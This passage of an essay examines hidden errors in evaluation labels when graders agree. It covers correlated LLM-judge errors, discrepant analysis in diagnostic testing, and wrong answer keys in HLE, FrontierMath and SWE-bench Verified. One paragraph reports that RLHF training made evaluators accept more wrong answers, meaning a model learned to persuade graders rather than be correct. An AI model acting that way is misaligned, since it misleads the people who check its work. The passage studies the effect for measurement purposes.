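These percentages don't give the hidden error rate, because some of the 389 sections had only one annotator, but another published figure is enough to calculate a minimum. Among the 1,339 agreed sections, the model flagged five of the six that annotators had marked as errors, and those five made up 2% of its flags there. The model must therefore have flagged at least 200 agreed sections, including at least 195 that every annotator had passed. Even if all 62 rejections were among those 195, at least 133 would be confirmed errors, so by the medical experts' standard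 about 10% or more of the agreed verdicts were wrong. The true rate could be much higher, since nobody reviewed most of the sections that both the annotators and the model had passed.

If the agreed labels count as the truth, the same 2% is the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. After medical experts or fact checkers reviewed the disputed sections, its precision was 90%. Individual annotators' recall, the share of known errors they found, was 21% by the medical experts' labels and 20% by the fact checkers', compared with 71% and 80% for the model. This comparison favours the model somewhat, because its own flags helped decide which sections the reviewers saw. New runs of GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which did not affect that choice, still had median recalls between 59% and 74%.

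The reviewers' verdicts are uncertain. They saw the annotators' and the model's comments, which may have persuaded them to find errors. Medical experts reported an error in 65% of their reviews before they considered the comments and in about 85% afterwards. Of the 20-point increase, 12 points came from cases where the expert had asked for more research and 8 from cases where the expert had found no error. Some of these changes were good corrections, as with ulcerative colitis, but a convincing comment can also be wrong.

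Reviewers also agreed poorly with each other. Two medical experts reviewing the same section gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and fact checkers did so 67% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05 for the medical experts, partly because they marked nearly every section as wrong. Low alpha makes a single reviewer's verdict a weak reference standard, though it doesn't prove that the errors weren't real.

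The definition of "error" also broadened between the first annotation and the review. Besides invented references, reviewers saw comments about missing information, which the original error label did not cover. Of the sections that medical experts judged wrong, 21% had a comment about citations and 22% had one about missing information. Many of these sections may have had other errors too, so subtracting them all would overcorrect. But some of the 10% reflects a stricter standard rather than flaws the annotators overlooked.

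Cecil and Freedman tried the same procedure on MedExpert, another team's dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts reviewed 65 sections that the model had flagged but the original annotators had not, and confirmed an error in 51 (78%). The confirmed errors ranged from a harmless claim that patients usually have their feet in stirrups during amniocentesis to a claim that bleeding after the procedure is normal. The experts also reviewed 59 sections where the dataset recorded an error but the model had found none, and rejected 27 of those recorded errors.

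The MedExpert result is also limited because its annotators were looking mainly for errors that could cause clinical harm, so some of the confirmed errors were outside their task. And most answers in the dataset had only one annotator, so the recheck shows that a single expert misses errors but gives no direct evidence that a second expert would have missed the same ones.

### Whether different graders miss different flaws

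If shared misses come from shared habits and knowledge, a project might reduce them by choosing graders who differ. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with language models as graders, because they can run many models on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

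Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of independent judges. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They all gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong.

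Some of the wrong verdicts may come from ambiguous sentences, where the majority label is only the most popular reading. But when Kohli used a different task with fixed correct answers, the judges' errors overlapped about as much, making the panel equivalent to two independent judges. Grouping the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would reach. Items can still differ in how hard they are for models in ways that human disagreement does not capture, and the variance result would then apply to those differences.

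Choosing models from different companies did not help. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and a panel with one model per company was equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Even changing the type of model may not be enough. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper and faster type of automated judge. Possible reasons include the judges' similar training and the human raters' use of conventions that the rubric did not state. The data could not separate these explanations.

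More recent models are more accurate but share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench, they averaged 92% accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Smaller open-weight models averaged 66%, and their errors correlated at only about 0.07 with those of the leading models. Adding five of these smaller models to a panel of six leading models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% that the three strongest models reached by themselves.

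A low correlation is less useful than it looks when one grader is much weaker. If two graders have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate at which both are wrong is

c = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The table applies this formula to the average figures from Hossain and colleagues to estimate roughly what would happen if a project used two of these models as its first graders.

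| Pair of graders | Both wrong | Disagreements | Hidden error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models | 4.8% | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| One leading and one open-weight model | 3.6% | 35% | 5.5% |

The mixed pair shares fewer errors, but it also agrees less often, so a slightly larger share of its agreed verdicts is wrong. With a perfect adjudicator, the mixed pair would reduce the final label error from 4.8% to 3.6%, but the adjudicator would have to review more than five times as many items. A better partner would be about as accurate as the first grader but make different mistakes. Such models were hard to find in these experiments.

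People's errors may overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent ones on the sentence tasks. That estimate treats annotators as interchangeable, and the annotators were not experts with the same training and guidelines. Kohli leaves open whether specialist models, or panels of both people and models, would do better.

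The medical data offer some support for combining people and models. The model found hundreds of errors that annotators had missed, but medical experts also confirmed errors in 173 sections that the model did not flag, and at least one annotator had marked most of these. The benefit of combining medical experts with fact checkers is less clear. The two groups reached different verdicts on 27% of the 834 sections, sometimes because they relied on different evidence. For example, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue. The medical expert accepted this as a possible complication, but the fact checker found no support for it on hospital websites and judged it a fabrication. Using graders with different expertise will send more such cases to an adjudicator, who must decide whether one grader missed a flaw or the two applied different standards.

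## What other fields found when only conflicting results were rechecked

Medical laboratories have long used a version of disagreement-triggered adjudication, called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. A laboratory wants to know a new test's sensitivity, the share of infected samples it detects, and its specificity, the share of uninfected samples it reports as negative, but can compare it only with an older test that also makes mistakes. The laboratory runs both tests on every sample and assumes they are right when they agree. When they conflict, it runs a third test and corrects the old test's result if the third contradicts it. It then scores the new test against the corrected results.

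The first two tests correspond to the two graders, and the third to the adjudicator. The laboratory is evaluating one of its first two tests, while an AI project usually evaluates the model that wrote the outputs. But a project that scores one of its own graders against the adjudicated labels is doing the same thing as the laboratory. In the first section's invented dataset of 1,000 outputs, the first grader was wrong on 104 items. Even if the adjudicator resolved every disagreement correctly, the labels would still contain the 34 errors that both graders made, so the first grader would appear to be wrong on only 70 items and to have an accuracy of 93.0% instead of 89.6%.

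### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 samples, 100 are infected. The new test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The old test detects 70% of infections but never gives a false positive. This example assumes that the tests miss infections independently of each other and that the third test is always right.

| | Infected | Uninfected | What the laboratory does |
|---|---|---|---|
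| **Both positive** | 63 | 0 | Counts as infected |
| **Only the new test positive** | 27 | 18 | Runs the third test |
| **Only the old test positive** | 7 | 0 | Runs the third test |
| **Both negative** | 3 | 882 | Counts as uninfected |

The third test sorts the 52 conflicting samples correctly. The laboratory now counts 63 + 27 + 7 = 97 infected samples, of which the new test detected 90, and reports a sensitivity of 90/97, or 92.8%. The true sensitivity is 90%. The reported figure is too high because it omits the three infections that both tests missed. These make up only 0.3% of the 948 agreed results but 3% of the infections, so even a very low hidden error rate can matter when the errors fall on the rarer class.

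Skipping the third test would have produced a different error. Measured against the old test alone, the new test's sensitivity is 63/70, or exactly 90%, which in this example happens to be correct. Its specificity is 885/930, or 95.2%, which is too low because the 27 infections that only the new test caught count as false positives. Retesting the conflicting results raises the specificity to the correct figure, 885/903 or 98.0%, but makes the sensitivity wrong.

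### When both tests miss the same samples

The example assumed that the tests' errors were independent. The bias grows if the tests tend to miss the same infections, perhaps because some swabs picked up very little material. The next table keeps each test's true sensitivity and specificity fixed and changes only the number of infections that both miss.

| Infections missed by both | Conflicts | Sensitivity against the old test | Sensitivity after retesting conflicts |
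|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 85.7% | 90.0% |
| 3 (independent errors) | 52 | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| 6 | 46 | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 38 | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the old test misses every infection that the new test misses, so the new test looks perfect even though it fails to detect a tenth of infections. This row also has the fewest conflicts, which a laboratory could easily mistake for a sign of accuracy.

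Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, give the algebra for the general case, in which the old test can also give false positives. With the letters changed to avoid a clash with earlier formulas, let I be the number of infected samples and T the number of those that the new test detects. The old test's errors fall into four groups. It misses x infections that the new test detects and u infections that the new test also misses. It gives y false positives on samples that the new test correctly calls negative, and v false positives that the new test shares. Measured against the old test, the new test's sensitivity is

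(T − x + v) / (I − x − u + v + y).

A perfect third test finds x and y, because those errors produce conflicts. Correcting them leaves

(T + v) / (I − u + v),

in which the only remaining errors are the shared ones. This figure is never lower than the true sensitivity, T/I, and it equals T/I only if u and v are both zero or the new test misses no infections at all.

Shared false positives bias the estimates most when infection is rare. If 10,000 samples contain the same 100 infections, and 50 of the new test's 198 false positives are also positive on the old test, retesting the conflicts gives a sensitivity of 140/147, or 95.2%. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is distorted more. It appears to be 140/288, or 49%, but is really 90/288, or 31%. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) likewise reports that the bias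 usually favours the new test, and that a low proportion of abnormal specimens particularly affects the estimates of sensitivity and positive predictive value.

Cancer screening has a related problem when participants have two tests in sequence and researchers never establish whether some of them have the disease. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* models this problem with tests resembling mammography and MRI. In the model, three factors determine the bias, which are the chance that both tests miss the same case, how common the disease is, and the share of participants who have an elective procedure.

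### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant analysis became controversial in the late 1990s, largely because of new chlamydia tests that amplified the bacterium's genetic material. The established method, growing the bacterium in cell culture, misses many infections, so anyone who treated culture results as the truth would count the extra infections found by the new tests as false positives. To try to correct this, researchers retested the samples on which the two methods disagreed.

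Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, assessed the bias under realistic conditions for these tests. They concluded that discrepant analysis typically gave less biased estimates of specificity than culture alone, with little appreciable bias remaining. The worked example supports this conclusion, since retesting moved specificity from 95.2% to the correct 98.0%.

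Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, rejected the conclusion and called the method unscientific, arguing that a new test should not help determine the true disease status used to judge it. In discrepant analysis, the new test's result helps decide which samples get a third test. Hadgu also questioned the near-perfect specificity figures for the amplification tests. These tests can react to contamination or dead bacteria, and a third test that also uses amplification may react in the same way.

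If the third test repeated 12 of the new test's 18 false positives in the worked example, the laboratory would count those 12 samples as infected. The new test's specificity would then appear to be 99.3% (885/891) instead of the true 98.0%, and its apparent sensitivity would rise further, to 93.6%. The defence of discrepant analysis on specificity therefore depends on the third test being accurate and not being prone to the same errors as the new test.

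Other modelling studies found the bias small in some conditions and large in others. The formula suggests why both sides could produce examples. If the first two tests both miss the same 1% of infections and share no false positives, discrepant analysis overstates a sensitivity of 90% by less than one percentage point. If they both miss the same 6%, it overstates it by almost six points. A laboratory can't tell which situation it is in, because it would need to know how many infections there were among the samples that nobody retested.

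According to Hawkins and colleagues, retesting conflicting results always raises the estimates, but the raised estimates can be closer to the truth than the originals or further from it, depending on how the old test's errors are distributed.

Comparing two tests with each other is safer than estimating either one's accuracy. Cheng, Macaluso and colleagues (2001), in *Relative Accuracy of Nucleic Acid Amplification Tests and Culture in Detecting Chlamydia*, warned that published estimates for the amplification tests were potentially biased, because researchers had confirmed results only for people who were positive on the new test and negative on culture. They used relative measures instead, which are less prone to this bias. In the worked example, the laboratory estimates the two sensitivities as 90/97 and 70/97. Both are too high, but their ratio, 90/70, is correct because the 97 cancels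 out. This works as long as the samples that were positive on both tests really are infected. Similarly, if the flaws that both graders report are real, an AI project could compare how often each grader catches flaws without knowing how many both missed.

### The US regulator's advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises manufacturers not to use results revised by discrepant resolution to estimate a test's accuracy, or even its agreement with another test. It describes the method as "just a more complicated wrong solution" to the problem of an imperfect comparison. The guidance is not legally binding. The FDA issued it after consulting its advisory panels about conflicting results in 1998 and releasing a draft for comment in 2003.

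The guidance includes a hypothetical study of 220 people, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and the comparison test agree on 211 people, or 95.9%, but both are wrong about seven of them. Six of those seven have the condition and tested negative on both tests. When the nine people with conflicting results are checked against a reference standard, the best available method of diagnosis, the new test is right about eight. Replacing the comparison test's results with the reference results for those nine people raises apparent agreement to 219 out of 220, or 99.5%, and gives the new test an apparent sensitivity of 45/46, or 97.8%. Its actual sensitivity, measured against the reference standard for all 220 people, is 86.3%.

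Most of this apparent improvement comes from the rules for revising the table. Only conflicting results are retested, so a retest can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve apparent agreement if used as the third test. With nine conflicts, the coin would match the new test four or five times on average, raising agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

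According to the FDA, retesting only the conflicts can show which test is right more often, but not by how much. The agency knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the conflicts alone, even with a reference standard. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers need to apply the reference standard to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree. If a study has no reference standard, the agency recommends publishing the original table and describing the results as agreement rather than accuracy.

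The guidance also urges caution with statistical models that try to estimate accuracy without a reference standard. Different models can fit the data equally well and still give very different answers, so FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's coin-flip model of annotators has the same weakness.

### Retesting some of the agreed samples

Testing every sample with the reference standard would remove the problem, but a laboratory that could afford to do so would have little need for the old test. Hawkins and colleagues developed a cheaper design, crediting the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier. The laboratory applies the accurate third test to the samples on which the first two tests disagree and to a random sample of those on which they agree, then scales up the results from each group. The calculation does not assume that the first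 two tests make independent errors.

Their invented example has 3,000 specimens. The old and new tests are both positive on 1,800 and both negative on 400. Only the new test is positive on 600, and only the old test on 200. A perfect third test checks 200 specimens chosen at random from each group. It shows that 5% of the shared positives and 15% of the shared negatives are wrong, which implies about 150 errors among the 2,200 agreed results, or 6.8%.

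The table compares three ways of using these data. The middle row is calculated from the example's figures, assuming that the laboratory resolves all the conflicts and does not recheck the agreed results.

| Method | New test's sensitivity | New test's specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **Treat the old test as the truth** | 90.0% | 40.0% |
| **Retest only the conflicts** | 98.6% | 61.3% |
| **Also retest a sample of agreed results** | 95.6% | 53.1% |

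Retesting only the conflicts overestimates both measures, though here it is still closer to the truth than no retesting. The sampled estimate of sensitivity has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The design uses 800 third tests, and Hawkins and colleagues calculate that checking the new test directly against the third would take about 1,450 of them for the same precision.

A perfect third test is a generous assumption, and they acknowledge that most applications don't have one. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), notes that experts typically advise against ordinary discrepant analysis because its estimates are biased. Modified versions also retest some of the agreed samples, but the review says more research is needed to establish whether they remove enough of the bias. That doubt is reasonable when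 the third test is imperfect, because retesting agreed samples can reveal errors shared by the first two tests but not errors shared by all three.

### What laboratories do now

Some recent studies still retest conflicts but keep the outcome separate from the main results. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (Tai, Chung and colleagues, 2026) compared a new test for 22 respiratory targets with an established one on 1,482 specimens. An independent laboratory retested the conflicting specimens with a third test, without knowing the original results. Tai and colleagues described the retest results but did not change the main analysis. Because only conflicting specimens were retested, they did not treat the third test as a reference standard or use it to decide which of the first two tests had erred. They also note that the specimens had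 been stored for longer by the retest, which could explain a different result.

Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, tested 1,544 samples of joint fluid with a genetic test and compared the results with laboratory culture. Further genetic tests supported the new test in 96% of its apparent false positives, which suggests that culture had missed many real infections. Counting these as correct would have raised the new test's sensitivity and specificity. Esteban and colleagues reported the follow-up but had good reason to leave the original figures unchanged. The follow-up tests relied on the same basic technique as the new test, so the two could share false positives, and samples negative on both the new test and culture got no follow-up. *Multicenter Evaluation of the BIOFIRE Blood Culture Identification 2 Panel* also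 reported its follow-up results without changing the original figures.

Other studies do recalculate agreement after investigating conflicting results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* investigated 62 such results and could not resolve 34. It still reports that positive agreement, the share of the comparison method's positive results that the new test matched, "improved to 95.3%" after the investigation.

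*Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* compared two tests for four respiratory viruses. It retested only the specimens on which they disagreed, took the majority of the three results as the consensus, and evaluated both original tests against it. The FDA advises against standards of this kind because the new test's own result helps determine the standard it is judged against.

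Running the third test on every specimen would not have helped under this rule, because two matching results are already a majority and a third can't change that. Likewise, when graders give pass-or-fail verdicts and the majority decides the label, a third expert, however careful, cannot correct an error the first two share. The third expert can correct it only if the project lets that expert's verdict override the other two, or at least has all three discuss the item before settling on a label.

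## How uninspected agreement distorts benchmark scores

If nobody rechecks the items on which the graders agree, the labels can appear more accurate than they are, the evaluated model's score is usually too high, and a comparison between models can favour the one whose flaws are harder to see. Knowing the size of one distortion does little to help estimate the others.

### Label accuracy

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 150 with easy flaws and 150 with hard ones, about 46 flawed outputs still pass after perfect adjudication. Only 95.4% of the final labels are right, but the project has no record of any mistakes because it counts every agreed label as correct.

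Testing the adjudicator doesn't reveal concordant errors. Suppose a team finds that its adjudicator errs on 10% of disputed items. The graders disagree on 8.85% of outputs, so the team might conclude that 0.9% of its labels are wrong and report an accuracy of 99.1%, when the true accuracy would be 94.5%.

The graders also look better than they are, as the new test did in the laboratory example. Their true detection rate is 70%, but it appears to be 83% when measured against the final labels.

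An automated judge can look worse than it is. A perfect judge would flag all 300 flaws, but the 46 that the experts missed would count as false alarms, for a precision of 85%. A judge that missed the same 46 would have a precision of 100%. In Cecil and Freedman's medical data, this effect put GPT-5's precision at 2% on the agreed sections. A team that tunes its judge to match such labels teaches it to miss the kinds of flaws the experts miss.

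### The score of a single model

In the same example, 70% of the outputs are sound, but the recorded pass rate is 74.6%. A single grader would have recorded 79%, so adding a second grader and an adjudicator removes about half of the excess.

Shared wrong fails push the score the other way. Let f be the share of outputs that are flawed, p the share of flawed outputs that both graders pass, and q the share of sound outputs that both graders fail. With a perfect adjudicator, the recorded pass rate is

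S = (1 − f)(1 − q) + f·p.

The score is too high when f·p is larger than (1 − f)q, and correct when the two are equal. If the graders in the example also jointly failed about 46 sound outputs, the recorded pass rate would be exactly 70%, though about 92 labels would be wrong. A benchmark can therefore have a correct overall score but poor labels, which would still be a problem for anyone using them to train or test a judge.

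The distortion can grow as a model improves. Suppose its developers fix all the easy flaws in the example and none of the hard ones. The true failure rate falls from 30% to 15%, while the recorded rate falls from 25.4% to 10.5%. The share of failures that go unrecorded rises from about 15% to 30%, because the remaining flaws are the ones graders tend to miss.

### Comparisons between models

Suppose two models each produce flawed outputs 30% of the time. Each grader independently notices a flaw with probability 0.95 in the first model's outputs, but only 0.45 in the second's. Both graders therefore miss 0.25% of the first model's flaws and 30.25% of the second's. Even if every disagreement is adjudicated perfectly, the first model scores 70.1% and the second 79.1%.

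The nine-point gap comes entirely from the graders. Even if the second model produced flawed outputs 42% of the time, it would score 70.7%, slightly higher than the first. A larger set of outputs would only make the misleading gap look more certain.

The disagreement rates are an unreliable warning. Graders disagree on about 3% of the first model's outputs and 15% of the second's, which might prompt a closer look at the second. But if graders noticed a third model's flaws only 5% of the time, they would also disagree on about 3% of its outputs. That model would score 97.1% despite having the same true failure rate of 30%.

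Training can produce differences of this kind. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, one version of RLHF raised an evaluator's acceptance rate for wrong answers from 41% to 65%. If two such evaluators made independent mistakes, they would both accept 17% of wrong answers before training and 42% afterwards. For a model that is wrong half the time, this increase alone would add nearly 13 points to the adjudicated score. The effect could be smaller with experts who have more time, or larger if some wrong answers are harder to recognise than others.

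Using the same graders and guidelines for both models does not make the errors cancel. If p and q are the same for both models, the difference between their recorded scores is

S₁ − S₂ = (f₂ − f₁)(1 − p − q).

The better model still scores higher as long as p + q is below 1, but the gap shrinks. With the values from the 1,000-output example, a true difference of ten points would appear as about 8.5. The errors cancel completely only when they change both scores by the same number of points.

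Two versions of one model that make similar mistakes probably have nearly equal values of p and q. The assumption is much weaker when one model makes crude mistakes and the other subtle ones, or when developers have trained only one of them to win human approval.

### Wrong answer keys

In many benchmarks, experts agree on an answer to each question once, and software then compares every model's answer with this answer key. If two experts approve the same wrong answer, scores usually fall because the software marks correct answers wrong. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer as the key passes.

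One natural way to look for wrong keys is to recheck the questions where a strong model disagrees with the key. This is another form of disagreement-triggered adjudication, with the key and the model as the first two graders. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 keys are wrong, and a perfect reviewer checks only the mismatches.

| | Questions | Original result | After reviewing mismatches | Correct result |
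|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Key right, model right** | 720 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| **Key right, model wrong** | 180 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Key wrong, model right** | 60 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| **Key wrong, model gives the same wrong answer** | 20 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| **Key wrong, model gives a different wrong answer** | 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| **Score** | 1,000 | 74% | 80% | 78% |

The original score is four points too low and the revised score is two points too high. As with the laboratories' retests, the review can change results in only one direction, so the 20 questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer still count as successes.

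The choice of model for triggering reviews can bias a comparison. Suppose a key is reviewed only when the first model's answer differs from it. On a 1,000-question benchmark, that model's wrong answers match 20 wrong keys, so it scores 80% although its true accuracy is 78%. A second model with the same true accuracy answers those 20 questions correctly, is marked wrong on them, and scores 76%. Reviewing the second model's mismatches as well would correct these keys. Keys that match a mistake common to every model would remain wrong, and language models often give the same wrong answers.

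Selecting for difficult questions can also bring wrong keys into a benchmark. Suppose 10% of candidate questions have wrong keys, and current models match 80% of the right keys but only 5% of the wrong ones. If the organisers keep only the questions on which the models fail to match the key, then out of every 1,000 candidates they keep 180 with right keys and 95 with wrong ones, so about 35% of the finished benchmark has wrong keys. Two experts checking the answers could remove many of these, but would leave the wrong keys they both find convincing.

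### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of them. Outside experts assessed each question, answer and explanation, and several language models attempted each question repeatedly. Internal experts then decided whether to accept each item. For questions that seemed repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them.

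Reviewers accepted 668 HLE items unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. This does not mean that three-quarters of HLE was wrong, because reviewers accepted an item only if they had positive evidence that it was correct. They classed an item as uncertain if, for example, experts could not agree or the question needed unusual assumptions. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which the usual scoring ignores.

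The published scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. For five of the seven models in the results table, the gain on the whole benchmark is about 26% of the gain on questions with a revised problem or answer. If scores on the other questions stayed about the same, roughly a quarter of the text-only questions in Zhai and colleagues' comparison had a revision that could affect the score.

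One original answer placed the cause of a complete oculomotor nerve palsy, a paralysis affecting eye movement, in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another question was about speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects it, and asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was below 1, because of small numerical differences between computing methods. The revised answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer might still defend the original answer, so this item may have been contestable rather than wrong.

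Zhai and colleagues summarise the average gain in accuracy as 7 to 10 percentage points, although individual gains in their results table range from 7.8 to 11.5. On questions with a revised problem or answer, the models scored between 8% and 20% before the revision and between 43% and 52% afterwards. In some of the earlier passes, the model may have repeated the key's mistake. In others, the revision may have been too minor to affect whether the model's answer matched.

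On the full benchmark, no model overtook another after the revisions, but the gaps between their scores changed. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. On the revised questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The original errors had therefore affected some models' scores more than others.

The revised questions also seem easier than the rest for most of the models. GPT-5.2 scored 52% on them, while the overall figures imply about 40% on the other questions. Perhaps the revised questions had seemed difficult mainly because their original answer keys marked correct answers wrong. Wrong keys may also remain among the uncertain questions and lower the scores there. The revisions may also have moved some keys towards mistakes that models share, since the experts saw model outputs as part of the evidence. Zhai and colleagues treated those outputs as supporting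 evidence and left the decisions to people, which reduces this risk without removing it.

The review covered every item, so its results describe the whole benchmark. But Zhai and colleagues do not report how many people originally approved each question or how HLE's organisers settled conflicts. Their results show that the original process missed many errors, but they do not show that two reviewers made the same error.

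### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and promised a thorough human review before it published new scores.

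The corrected version followed in June. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The rate was 43% in the three easier tiers and 38% in Tier 4, the hardest.

Mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, but Epoch AI's account of the correction does not give the number of reviewers per problem or the rule for settling conflicts. The errors may have got past one reviewer or several, so it is too early to call them concordant. The 42% figure covers the whole benchmark, not just a suspicious part of it, but it could be too low if people reread only the problems the AI had flagged, because they would not have found mistakes that both the AI and the original reviewers missed.

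Scores rose for all models after the correction, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, reached 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. If each of the 147 errors had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, even a perfect model could have scored only 58% on the original version. Some errors may have been less damaging, but a benchmark with so many can make a strong model seem to have reached the limit of its ability.

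An earlier correction shows that a single fault can affect models unevenly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the organisation fixed the scoring of one Tier 4 problem and regraded the answers that models had already given. Only four configurations of GPT-5.2 and one of GPT-5 Pro gained credit. The other models had not solved the problem, so the fault had not lowered their scores. The tier has 48 private problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

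Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but the answer key was for the problem its author had intended. Comparing the models' answers might have exposed the mistake, since they agreed on an answer that differed from the key.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024, provides stronger evidence of shared errors. In each task, a model must fix a problem in real software, and it passes only if its code passes every test, so the tests serve as the answer key. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, partly to remove those with unfair tests or unclear instructions. The reviewers came from a group of 93 developers with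 Python experience.

OpenAI does not explain in its 2026 audit how it combined the three reviews. If a task needed at least two approvals, then at least two reviewers approved every faulty task in the final set, and those approvals were concordant errors by the audit's standard.

That audit covered 138 tasks (27.6% of the set) that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. In 49 of these, the tests demanded specific details that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the instructions had not mentioned. The other seven had different faults.

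One test, for example, tried to import a function named "get_annotation", but the instructions never gave that name. A programmer who solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. A reviewer comparing the instructions with the original solution could easily miss this, because the original solution contains the function. To notice the fault, a reviewer has to imagine another correct solution and ask whether it would pass.

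The 59.4% fault rate does not apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose 138 that a strong model often failed. Even if none of the other 362 has a fault, the overall rate is 16.4%, which is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch AI was confident in that estimate mainly because three annotators had independently assessed each task. Their approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, although the later reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard.

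The faulty tests also distorted comparisons between models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the instructions. OpenAI took this as a sign of contamination, meaning that the model had been trained on material about the tasks. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the instructions did not clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points of the full benchmark score. A model of equal programming ability that had not been trained on the material could lose most of those points.

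The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible without prior knowledge, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6%. Small differences between top scores might then reflect the models' training data as much as their programming ability.

The audit started with o3's failures, so it was well suited to finding tests that are too strict. It was less likely to find tests that are too lenient, because faulty code can pass those and nobody then has a reason to look. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, with an automated process that used models' attempts and records of their failures to flag likely faults. The attempts could include wrong solutions that had passed, but reviewers cannot find those from a record of failures.

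## Auditing a random sample of agreed items

To measure its hidden error rate, a project has to recheck some of the items its graders agreed on. Rechecking every item, as Zhai and colleagues did with Humanity's Last Exam, takes a lot of work. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took less work because it covered only tasks a strong model often failed, but it gives no error rate for the rest. If a project rechecks a random sample of agreed items instead, it can estimate the error rate among all of them and calculate the margin of error. Hawkins and colleagues used the same method in medicine when they retested some matching results.

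### Drawing the sample

Before drawing the sample, the team freezes the labels and lists every agreed item. If annotators keep editing the labels, the audit's result no longer applies, because it covers only one version of the dataset.

The team then divides the list into strata, most usefully by separating outputs that both graders passed from outputs that both failed. Wrong passes raise scores and wrong fails lower them, and the two may not be equally common. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out multi-stage analyses, labels decisions as "go" or "no-go". When human experts reviewed a sample of these decisions, a majority of the experts disagreed with 4 of the 20 "go" labels but only 1 of the 40 "no-go" labels. It is also worth stratifying by subject and stated confidence if the graders recorded them, since errors are probably concentrated in hard subjects and low-confidence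 verdicts.

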